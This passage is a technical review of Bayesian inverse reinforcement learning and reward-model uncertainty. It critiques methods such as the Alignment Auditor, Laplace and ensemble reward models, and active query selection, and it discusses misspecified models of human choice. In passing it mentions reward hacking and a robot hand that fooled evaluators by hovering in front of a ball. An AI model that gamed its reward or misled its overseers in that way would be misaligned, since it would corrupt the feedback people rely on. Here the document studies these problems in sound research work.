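Edges cause problems for any split that relies on variances, as the earlier example of perfectly rational choice showed. An analyst who uses QVIRL for its speed could first run ValueWalk on a small version of the same problem, which is one of the uses its designers suggest.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to language models with up to 1 billion parameters, to infer the objective a model learned in training and estimate how reliable that inference is. The paper uses models trained with reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text, and pairs each model's continuation of a prompt with one from the same model before that training. The method treats the trained model's continuation as preferred in every pair.

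The Auditor models the reward of a text as a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation. The weights have independent Gaussian priors, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies the likelihood. The Auditor approximates the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own variance and sets every correlation between weights to zero. It processes the pairs of texts in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

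Bou and colleagues track the log-determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior shrinks in volume. It fell in every round for Llama-3.2-1B, and they present this as direct evidence that non-identifiability was decreasing.

But more data of the same kind cannot, by definition, reduce non-identifiability. The log-determinant sums over all directions, so it falls when the data inform any of them, even if the pairs leave some direction unidentified.

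The mean-field approximation makes the problem worse because it can understate the posterior variance. Suppose two weights, a and b, have independent N(0, 1) priors, and the data are n reports of their sum, each with error variance 1. The posterior precision matrix has 1 + n on the diagonal and n elsewhere. Inverting it gives each weight a true variance of (1 + n)/(1 + 2n), which approaches ½ as n grows. The best mean-field Gaussian instead uses the reciprocal of each diagonal entry, 1/(1 + n), which approaches zero. This is the variance a would have if b were known exactly.

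| Reports of a + b | True variance of each weight | Mean-field variance of each weight | True variance of a − b | Mean-field variance of a − b | True log-determinant | Mean-field log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | −3.0 | −4.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | −5.3 | −9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 | −7.6 | −13.8 |

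No report contains information about a − b, so its true variance never changes. Its variance under the mean-field posterior nevertheless shrinks almost to zero. Even the true log-determinant falls without limit, although a − b remains just as unidentifiable.

This false certainty carries over from one round of inference to the next. Suppose the first round has 100 reports of a + b, and the second has a single report of a − b with error variance 1. The estimate of a − b should move two thirds of the way towards the new report, but it moves only 2% of the way if the mean-field posterior from the first round is used as the prior for the second.

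Language-model features often vary together, so similar errors are likely in the Auditor, though their size depends on the features. An analyst could measure these errors by fitting a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix and comparing the variances, at least for smaller numbers of features.

### A measure that cannot fail

Bou and colleagues also say that if the posterior expands from one round to the next, this may signal conflicting data or a misspecified reward. In their model, a correctly optimised posterior can't expand. At the optimum, the precision of each weight satisfies

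new precision = old precision + average over q of [ the sum over pairs of α²p(1 − p)x² ],

where x is the difference in that feature between the two texts, p is the model's probability for the preference and α plays the role of β. The added term is never negative. The log-determinant therefore falls in every round, even if somebody assigns the preferences by tossing a coin.

Contradictory preferences can even make the log-determinant fall faster. In the example with 20 choices, the posterior was much narrower after an even split between A and B than after a unanimous record. An auditor who relied on the log-determinant would therefore be most reassured by the person whose choices seemed random.

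The Auditor's other results are more informative. When Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train the original model, the first round's reward produced broken text such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words only because it was incoherent. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the toxicity classifier used to train the experts. This is good evidence that more pairs improved the average reward estimate. The evidence doesn't depend on the posterior's width, because the training used only the posterior mean.

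### Variance and distance from the training data

The Auditor's uncertainty also seemed to rise where it should, on texts unlike the training texts. The variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's Mahalanobis distance from the training texts, a measure that accounts for the spread and correlation of the features. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model "is aware of its own uncertainty".

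Much of this correlation follows from the choice of a linear reward. If a text has features x₁, x₂ and so on, the mean-field variance of its reward is

σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + …,

where σ₁² is the variance of the first weight. The Auditor rescales every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training texts. Under the prior, all the weights have the same variance, so the variance of a reward is proportional to the squared distance from the average text. If the features were uncorrelated, the variance would match the squared Mahalanobis distance perfectly before the Auditor had seen a single preference.

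Real features are correlated, which weakens the match under the prior. With many pairs and a full covariance matrix, the match would be closer again, because a linear model has the most information about directions in which the training texts vary most. Bou and colleagues do not report the correlation under the prior or with shuffled preferences, so one can't tell from their 0.989 how much the preferences contributed. The variance may still help flag unusual texts, but the distance itself would too.

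The same formula gives a text with exactly average features a reward of zero and no variance, even before any data is observed. This certainty arises entirely because the model has no constant term.

The Auditor divides its uncertainty about predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It finds that most of the uncertainty for single texts is aleatoric. But the epistemic part depends on the mean-field posterior, so in the example it would be close to zero for a comparison that depended on a − b, even though the data provide no information about that comparison.

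### Laplace approximations and ensembles

Most reward models for language models use simpler methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a trained reward model, which has about 512 parameters, and leaves the rest of the network fixed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes related work that applies the approximation to small sets of weights added inside the network. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) assigns aleatoric uncertainty to the features and epistemic uncertainty to the last layer, but does not divide the epistemic part further.

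The last-layer method's uncertainty is the easiest to split into data-driven and prior-driven parts. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several approaches, writes the method's precision matrix as a sum over comparisons, which is the information from the data, plus a constant times the identity matrix, which is the prior precision. Rodgers's identity therefore applies directly, and an analyst could compute both parts of the covariance from matrices already in memory, though *RewardUQ* does not do so.

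To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor p(1 − p) from each comparison, following earlier work. This factor is never more than ¼, so every comparison is treated as at least four times as informative as it is. If A is better by 3, the data weight after 20 choices would be 0.98 instead of 0.64. *RewardUQ* multiplies all its reported standard deviations by a scaling factor, which can correct their average size but cannot restore the difference in information between close and lopsided comparisons.

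Ensembles train several reward models from different starting points and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. Models that agree about every comparison can still differ in the overall level of their rewards, and *RewardUQ* warns that this can inflate the reported spread. It adds a penalty that keeps the rewards centred on zero. The spread in level then depends on the penalty rather than the starting points, and neither is evidence about people's preferences.

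Centring matters even more because *RewardUQ* bounds a preference using the highest plausible reward for one answer and the lowest for the other, which ignores any correlation between their errors. In the example with three outcomes and ten reports, r(A) and r(B) each have a posterior standard deviation of 0.66. These add up to 1.31, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.32. Without centring, uncertainty about the level, which cancels in the comparison, would make the bound four times too wide.

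In the experiments, the Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but no method was best in all of them. Starting from a language model already trained to judge answers mattered more than the choice between many of the methods.

### Inference in a subspace

A whole network, unlike a last layer, is usually too large for a full covariance matrix. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the whole network vary, but only in a few directions. They first train it briefly on some preferences and record how its parameters change. The main directions of change define a subspace, usually with 200 dimensions, and their method, PreferenceEKF, maintains a Gaussian posterior over that subspace.

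After each answer, PreferenceEKF updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the model as linear near the current estimate and doesn't need to revisit old answers. On 12 simulated robot and maze tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF fitted held-out preferences as well as or better than four rival methods, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. Its predicted probabilities had the lowest calibration error on the task that Zhou and Biyik used to test calibration.

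Unlike the Auditor, PreferenceEKF keeps the correlations within its subspace, so data on only a + b would not make its estimate of a − b certain. Each update is linear and Gaussian, so the covariance split applies at every step, apart from error in the linear approximation and any noise the filter adds between answers. The split would show a large contribution from the prior, because 60 answers can inform at most 60 of the 200 directions, and the other 140 or more still have at least their starting variance.

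The method assigns zero variance outside the subspace. The networks in these tests have 4,096 weights between their two hidden layers alone, so the method treats more than 95% of the directions in parameter space as known. Many of these directions may hardly affect the reward. But the early preferences may have contained no information about some of the directions in which the network barely moved during the first training run, and the posterior should stay wide there. Random directions worked about as well as the learned ones once the subspace was large enough, so an analyst can use them to check whether the answer depends on the choice of subspace.

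The calibration scores test only predicted preferences, so a model that is certain of the reward's overall level gets the same score as one that is completely unsure of it.

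## When the model of human choice is wrong

Every split described so far takes the choice model as given. "Data-driven" therefore means driven by the data as interpreted through that model, so a data-driven result can still be wrong if the model is wrong.

In the earlier example, A is better than B by 1, and the observer assumes β = 1 when the person's β is 2. The table, computed with the Laplace approximation and an N(0, 2) prior on the difference, shows how the posterior changes as the record grows.

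| Choices observed | Estimated difference | Posterior standard deviation | Data weight | Standard deviations between estimate and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.91 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.9995 | 32 |

By the data weight, the choices determine the estimate almost completely, yet it is twice the true value.

With unlimited data, a posterior generally contracts around the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, in KL divergence averaged over the questions asked. If no reward fits exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which questions are asked. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris over a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, the London trip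 without coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee from 30% to 40%. Psychologists call this a context effect. The Boltzmann model rules it out because adding an option can only lower the probability of choosing each of the others.

If nobody picks the trip without coffee and β = 1, answers to the two-trip question imply that Paris is better by 0.85, while answers to the three-trip question imply 0.41. The posterior then contracts around 0.62 if an analyst asks both questions equally often, and around 0.45 if nine questions in ten include the third trip.

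### Unknown β

Because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, behaviour identifies only β times the reward.

Suppose the observer thinks β = 1 and β = 2 are equally likely, keeps the N(0, 2) prior on the difference, and then learns that the person picks A exactly 88% of the time. The difference must be 2 if β = 1, or 1 if β = 2. The posterior probability of β = 1 is 49%, and the difference has a variance of 0.25, which seeing more choices would not reduce. If the prior variance had been 20, the probability of β = 1 would have been 65%, so the reward's scale is prior-driven.

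The scale doesn't affect which option is best, but it matters if an analyst compares the reward with something outside the model, such as another person's reward or a cost in fixed units.

An error in β does more harm if β varies between situations. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1.5. The person compares A with B when fresh (β = 2) and B with C when tired (β = 1). An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 2 and 1.5. The observer still ranks the outcomes correctly, but thinks that an even lottery between A and C is better than B by 0.25, when it is worse by 0.25.

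### When the planner is unknown

The number β is a very short description of how a person turns wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), call the full description a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Their argument has six steps:

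1. At best, an observer can learn the person's whole policy. Watching for longer then adds nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.
2. Every reward function fits this policy under some planner. One planner fits them all, because it ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.
3. The observer therefore needs another reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward. An obvious candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (its Kolmogorov complexity).
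4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. A program for any fitting pair also yields the policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward. A little more code then turns the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
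5. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely affects the complexity. A person who pursues what they like acts exactly like one who pursues what they hate and has the opposite likes.
6. The right pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include details about biases that the policy doesn't supply.

Steps 2 and 5 have very short proofs. Step 4 requires a programming language in which the extra code is short. Step 6 is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with evidence such as differences between cultures in how people explain the same behaviour. But step 5 is enough to rule out simplicity as a guide, since a rule that does not distinguish a reward from its negative is useless for deciding what to do.

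The identification split shows what happens to the uncertainty. The policy π is still the identified part, but the variance of the reward given the policy now has two terms:

Var(r | π) = E[ Var(r | π, planner) | π ] + Var( E[r | π, planner] | π ).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the planner is known, such as uncertainty about potential shaping. The second is the disagreement between planners that fit the same policy. No amount of observed behaviour removes either term.

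| What the observer knows about the planner | What one person's policy leaves unidentified |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann with known β | Potential shaping |
| Boltzmann with unknown positive β | Potential shaping and the scale |
| Boltzmann with β of unknown sign | Potential shaping, the scale and the sign |
| Nothing | The whole reward |

For example, let β be either 1 or −1 with equal probability, where −1 describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If the person picks A 73% of the time, the difference is either 1 or −1. Its posterior mean is 0 and its variance is 1, even with unlimited data.

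### Ways around the argument

If the observer instead gives β = 1 a prior probability of 99%, the mean becomes 0.98 and the variance falls to 0.04. The assumption that people usually choose what they prefer determines the sign almost completely, but observing more choices never changes the 99%, because both values of β explain the choices equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

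People disagree about how many such assumptions an observer needs. In the discussion below Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a commenter argued that a few natural constraints would rule out the absurd pairs. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is clearly not trying to do what they hate. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to reject, but replied that many wrong rewards would remain, and that ruling them all out would take so much information that it would amount to writing the right reward by hand. An introductory note to the post says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other forms of regularisation. The absurd pairs are the easy cases, and it is much harder to tell whether someone who keeps putting off a task doesn't care about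 it or is bad at starting.

Partial knowledge of the planner makes reward inference much more accurate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the type of bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice impaired the inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom because a better one at the top is too far ahead for them to consider. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

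Learning the planner from data is harder. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

An observer can also collect other evidence, such as what people say they want. Strictly, the argument still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour and needs its own planner. The extra evidence is still useful when the two kinds of evidence are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

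### Which errors are tolerable

*Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse's thesis, identifies which errors in the choice model are harmless. It uses two standards, both for the environment where the observer saw the behaviour. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, while the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

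| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust by the weaker standard. For example, it still meets that standard when a person takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It also meets the standard in the earlier example of the fresh and tired person, but the lottery in that example was a new choice, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

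An error in the discount factor is worse. The thesis proves that, except in trivial environments, any choice model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping fails even the weaker standard if the discount factor is wrong. Shaping cancels out only when the shaping term uses the person's discount factor. If the two factors differ by 0.05, a shaping term of size X shifts the value of a move by 0.05X, and X can be as large as we like because behaviour doesn't identify it. A small error in the discount factor can therefore turn a harmless ambiguity into a wrong decision. The thesis proves a similar result for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

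These results distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones but don't measure how much damage an error does. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure this damage in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Can small errors do great damage?

Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, although one of their theorems is alarming. When actions are continuous and the observer uses maximum likelihood, they can construct, for any finite dataset, a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

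In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter θ determines whether high or low actions are better. Suppose the observer sees one action, close to 1, and infers a high θ. The constructed person behaves normally unless θ is almost zero. In that case, they are a billion times more likely than usual to act within a tiny window around the observed action. The window is so narrow that the overall policy hardly changes, but the observer should now infer that θ is almost zero. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, because the construction places the bias exactly where the data are.

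Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log probability of each action curves downwards everywhere, with curvature of at least c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

We can test the bound on the person with β = 2 whom the observer takes to have β = 1. The KL divergence is 0.067. If the difference in reward must lie between 1 and 2, then c is 0.07 and the bound is 1.9, compared with an actual squared error of 1. If the difference could be as high as 5, c falls to about 0.0002 and the bound rises to about 740. Along unidentified directions the curvature is zero, so the theorem does not apply. Skalse's thesis criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward and for leaving it unclear when the curvature condition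 holds.

Their experiments were encouraging. In every simulation, small errors in the model of human choice led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people in gridworlds underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily, and those in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. But each task had only one unknown reward parameter, so few of the ambiguities that make larger problems difficult could arise.

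### Evidence from real choices

Most methods that learn rewards from comparisons assume that people prefer the fragment of behaviour with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people instead prefer the fragment with less regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose a traveller receives a reward of −1 for each step until reaching a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, but most people would prefer the steps towards it.

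Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore assigned the participants' actual answers probabilities of about 54% and 57% (geometric means), so the regret model was better but neither was good. When Knox and colleagues used the preferences to learn the reward, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with small datasets, while both models always did so with large ones.

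De Peuter and colleagues compared models of how people choose which of two voting districts looks more compact. Their cognitive model assumes that people are noisy both in estimating each option's value and in comparing its features. A rival model, the linear context logit, lets the weight on each feature depend on the available options. The last column of the table shows agreement with rankings that people had given separately, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

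| Choice model | Total loss on unseen choices | Agreement with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model with learned context effects | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The cognitive model predicted choices only 2% better than Bradley-Terry, but its inferred values agreed with the rankings almost four times as well. The linear context logit predicted choices better than the cognitive model, but its values agreed with the rankings less than half as well. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a model's inferred values matched what people valued. However, there were only six sets of rankings, and the more complex models needed extra regularisation to agree with them.

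### Modelling what evaluators believe

A choice model can also be wrong about what people think they are judging. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs as a list of features, such as "ball grasped", each believed to be present to some degree.

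Suppose the rewards for grasping the ball and for hovering in front of it have independent N(0, 1) priors, and every video of hovering looks like grasping to the person giving feedback. An analyst who takes the feedback at face value will grow increasingly certain that hovering is exactly as good as grasping. If the analyst instead models the person's mistaken belief, all the feedback applies to grasping and the variance for hovering stays at 1. The better model results in more uncertainty, and all of the extra uncertainty is prior-driven.

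Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are linear combinations of the features that evaluators believe they see across all observations. Here, a side view that reveals hovering would be enough. The analyst doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features, because a richer model also works if it can represent the same rewards and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

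### What checks can reveal

A posterior predictive test compares the real choices with choices simulated from the posterior. This would expose the context effect in the travel example. If 1,000 people answered each question, the fitted model would predict about 650 choices of Paris for each question. The actual numbers, 700 and 600, are both more than three standard deviations from that prediction.

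A conflict between prior and data can also be a warning that the model of choice is wrong. If A is better by 1, the person has β = 5 and the observer assumes β = 1, the estimate approaches 5, which is 3.5 prior standard deviations from the prior mean. However, the conflict doesn't show whether the prior or the assumed β is wrong. A wrong β can also go unnoticed. If the true β is 2, the estimate approaches 2, which is only 1.4 standard deviations from the prior mean and would not raise concern.

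Checking the choices cannot detect an error that leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because if two combinations of planner and reward give every possible record the same probability, every test statistic has the same distribution under both. Such errors are common when the reward is flexible. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the entropy-regularised model exactly for some reward. With unlimited data from one environment and an unrestricted reward, the model would therefore pass a predictive test of its choice probabilities whatever the person did.

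For example, if people compare fragments by regret but the analyst assumes they compare them by total reward, a reward equal to the negative of each step's regret fits their choices perfectly. For a traveller in a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, this inferred reward is 0 for each step right and −2 for each step left, although the true reward is −1 for every step. Knox and colleagues could tell the two models apart because they had chosen the payoffs. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs would need comparisons from a second corridor with the goal at the left-hand end, where the inferred reward would still favour going right, away from the goal.

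## Using the distinction to choose questions and actions

More observations of the same kind help with features that the data identify but measure poorly, but not with unidentified features. To learn about unidentified features, the observer needs to see choices in a different environment or under a different discount factor, or to collect another kind of feedback. When none of these is available, the observer has to rely on an assumption and should state it. For example, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) selects the average of all the rewards that fit the behaviour, and that average depends on a chosen prior.

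### How much an answer should reveal

The expected information gain of a question is how much its answer will, on average, reduce the entropy of the posterior. It equals the entropy of the observer's current prediction of the answer, minus the entropy that prediction would still have if the observer knew the reward.

Suppose the answer is a report y = gᵀr + error, where g lists the weights on the rewards, the error has variance σ², and the current posterior covariance is Σ. The observer's prediction for y has variance gᵀΣg + σ². With the reward known, only σ² would remain. A normal distribution with variance V has entropy ½ log(2πeV), so the expected information gain is

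½ log(gᵀΣg + σ²) − ½ log σ² = ½ log(1 + gᵀΣg/σ²) = ½ log(1 + λ).

Here λ is the question's information ratio, with the current posterior as the prior. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits.

When λ is zero, the gain is ½ log 1 = 0. The information an answer gives about a single quantity is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the answer and that quantity. In the example with three outcomes, the overall level of the rewards is uncorrelated with every difference between them, so ρ = 0 for any comparison of A, B and C, and the observer learns nothing about the level. If the prior linked the level to the differences, the observer could learn something about the level indirectly, but would still learn nothing about the unidentified component P(r − m) from any answer.

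The table gives the expected gain from one more report after the first ten, again with error variance 1. In the last row, the person says how much better A is than getting nothing, which has a known reward of 0.

| Next question | Information about all three rewards | Information about the overall level |
|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 0.07 bits | 0 |
| Even lottery over A and B, compared with C | 0.34 bits | 0 |
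| A compared with C | 0.35 bits | 0 |
| A compared with nothing | 0.26 bits | 0.19 bits |

The observer would learn almost nothing from a tenth comparison of A with B because the first nine measured that difference well. An observer who wants to learn as much as possible about the rewards should choose the comparison of A with C from these four questions. If the observer has to decide whether to provide anything at all, they should compare A with nothing, even though that question's total gain is lower.

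For choices, the observer takes the randomness of the predicted choice and subtracts the average randomness that would remain if the reward were known. This removes the aleatoric part, which no question can reduce. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information about the reward.

### Learning the reward or learning what to do

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to choose demonstrations. At each step the learner picks a starting state, and an expert who follows the Boltzmann model demonstrates a single action or a whole trajectory from there. The learner then updates its posterior over rewards and picks another starting state.

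They propose two criteria for picking the state. Reward-EIG maximises the expected information about the reward function. PAC-EIG is for a learner whose goal is a good policy of its own, called the apprentice policy. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible. In each state, each alternative action is labelled as no better than the apprentice's action, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by more. PAC-EIG maximises the expected information about these labels.

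The criteria can disagree because some facts about the reward don't affect any decision. Suppose that β = 1 and that in one state A is better than B by either 0.5 or 3, with equal probability. In another state, C is either better or worse than D by 0.5. Watching one choice gives 0.13 bits about the reward in the first state and 0.04 bits in the second. Reward-EIG is therefore higher for the question about A and B, although A is the right action either way. PAC-EIG is zero for that question and higher for the one about C and D.

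Neither criterion rewards questions about potential shaping, because demonstrations in a single environment carry information only about the expert's policy.

Older criteria could count randomness in the expert's actions as uncertainty that more data would reduce. One of them, proposed by Kweon and colleagues in 2023, has the expert act where the predicted actions are most random. Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, where all actions are equally good and the expert picks among them at random. The criterion selected the jail every time, so the learner gained no useful information.

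Even genuine uncertainty about the expert's policy may be impossible to reduce in practice. In another of their examples, with β = 2, one state offers an action worth either 5 or 7 and an alternative worth 1. In a second state, either action might be better. A criterion from 2009 measures the entropy of the expert's unknown action probabilities, which is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so a learner using it would ask about the first. But the expert would choose the better action there more than 99.9% of the time even if it were worth only 5, so seeing one choice would yield only about 0.00015 bits about the reward, compared with 0.085 bits in the second state.

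Measuring information about the apprentice's total loss would not work either. Suppose one of two actions is worth 50 and the other −100, and the apprentice cannot tell which is which, so it takes a safe action worth 0. Its loss is 50 either way, so no question can give it information about the loss, even though a single answer revealing the better action would let it avoid that loss. PAC-EIG avoids this problem by tracking each alternative action separately.

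### What the tests found

Bajgar and colleagues ran each test on 16 random instances. In the gridworld with the jail, both new criteria led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations every time.

On 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting states, the best criterion was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the apprentice visits it. By the 50th question, the apprentice's policy had no regret and met the PAC standard with ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, so the advantage came from the weighting. On 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the reward-based and policy-based criteria performed about equally well on both goals. ActiveVaR, an older method that queries states where the apprentice's loss might be largest, roughly matched them.

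The theorem also bounds the expected number of questions PAC-EIG needs. For the 10 × 10 grids, the bound is about nine trillion, which is too large to be a useful forecast, but it does guarantee that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck as the jail-seeking criterion did.

Choosing good questions requires a good posterior. In the tests of QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states in 8 × 8 grids. QVIRL's posterior led to nearly as much improvement as ValueWalk's samples, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions. This fits the earlier finding that a tuning constant largely sets the width of AVRIL's posterior. In Lunar Lander, the learner chose among 100 candidate starting states and received ten steps of demonstration each time. Choosing with QVIRL's uncertainty did substantially better than choosing at random, under both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR.

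### When the ambiguity is harmless and when it isn't

Uncertainty that comes entirely from the prior can be harmless. For example, shaping never changes the best policy in the environment where the observer watched the person, so an apprentice who will act only there can ignore uncertainty about shaping.

A change in the environment can make it matter. In the example with two places, two of the rewards that fit give −1.31 for staying in X. Moving to Y gives −0.31 under the first, which has v = 0 everywhere, and −9.31 under the second, which has v(Y) = 10. Suppose a shuttle starts carrying anyone who stays in X to Y. Both actions in X now lead to Y, so the better action is the one with the higher immediate reward. The person should still walk under the first reward but wait for the shuttle under the second.

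For any v, walking is better by

1 − 0.9 × [v(Y) − v(X)],

and watching the person before the shuttle existed says nothing about v. With independent N(0, 1) priors on the rewards and a known policy, the probability that walking is better is 80%. If the prior variance for the two moves is 100 instead of 1, it is 67%. The two analysts agree perfectly about the best policy in the old environment and would go on disagreeing about the new one however long they watched the old one.

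The general rule takes one line to derive. Every reward that fits has the form g(s, a) + v(s) − γE_old[v(s′)], where g depends only on the known policy and E_old averages over next states in the old environment. Subtracting the shaping term for the new environment, v(s) − γE_new[v(s′)], doesn't change the best policy there, and it leaves

g(s, a) + γ( E_new[v(s′)] − E_old[v(s′)] ).

The unknown v therefore matters only for actions whose consequences have changed. Watching people choose in X with the shuttle running would reveal v(Y) − v(X), the only quantity the decision depends on.

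### Transferring an inferred reward

A reward is "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward throughout a set of environments, a definition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes from Fu and colleagues. Behaviour from a single environment generally does not guarantee that the inferred reward is disentangled. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that, for a wide class of choice models, any difference in how the environment responds to actions can make the optimal policies under the inferred reward wrong. A change in the discount factor can do the same for every choice model whose predicted behaviour is unaffected by shaping.

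*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has more encouraging results under extra conditions. It gives a condition under which a reward inferred from one expert transfers when the dynamics change slightly. A reward inferred from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough.

An observer can transfer a reward to a new environment without fully identifying it. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward inferred from two environments is safe to use in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the reward down any further. They tested this in a gridworld with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent around. Because the agent can't affect the wind, the reward can't be fully identified, no matter how many experts are observed. But after watching four experts under different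 wind patterns, they could infer a reward that, though still ambiguous, gave optimal policies under other patterns too.

An observer can also choose which environment to learn from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each available set of dynamics to get a reliable initial estimate, then select the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. This needed significantly fewer demonstrations in their experiments, and the rate in their guarantee doesn't depend on how many environments are available. The guarantee covers any dynamics, but if every available environment leaves the same feature unidentified, choosing among them won't identify it.

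### Cautious action

Sometimes an agent has to act before anyone can answer its questions. If it maximises the expected reward, it ignores its uncertainty, because its choice depends only on the posterior mean. A cautious agent could instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each mean.

In the example with three outcomes and ten reports, A has an estimated reward of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.65. If providing nothing is worth 0, an agent that maximises the mean provides A. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations values A at −0.16 and provides nothing. Most of that penalty comes from uncertainty about the unidentified overall level. If the level were known to equal its estimate, the second agent would value A at 0.54 and both agents would provide it.

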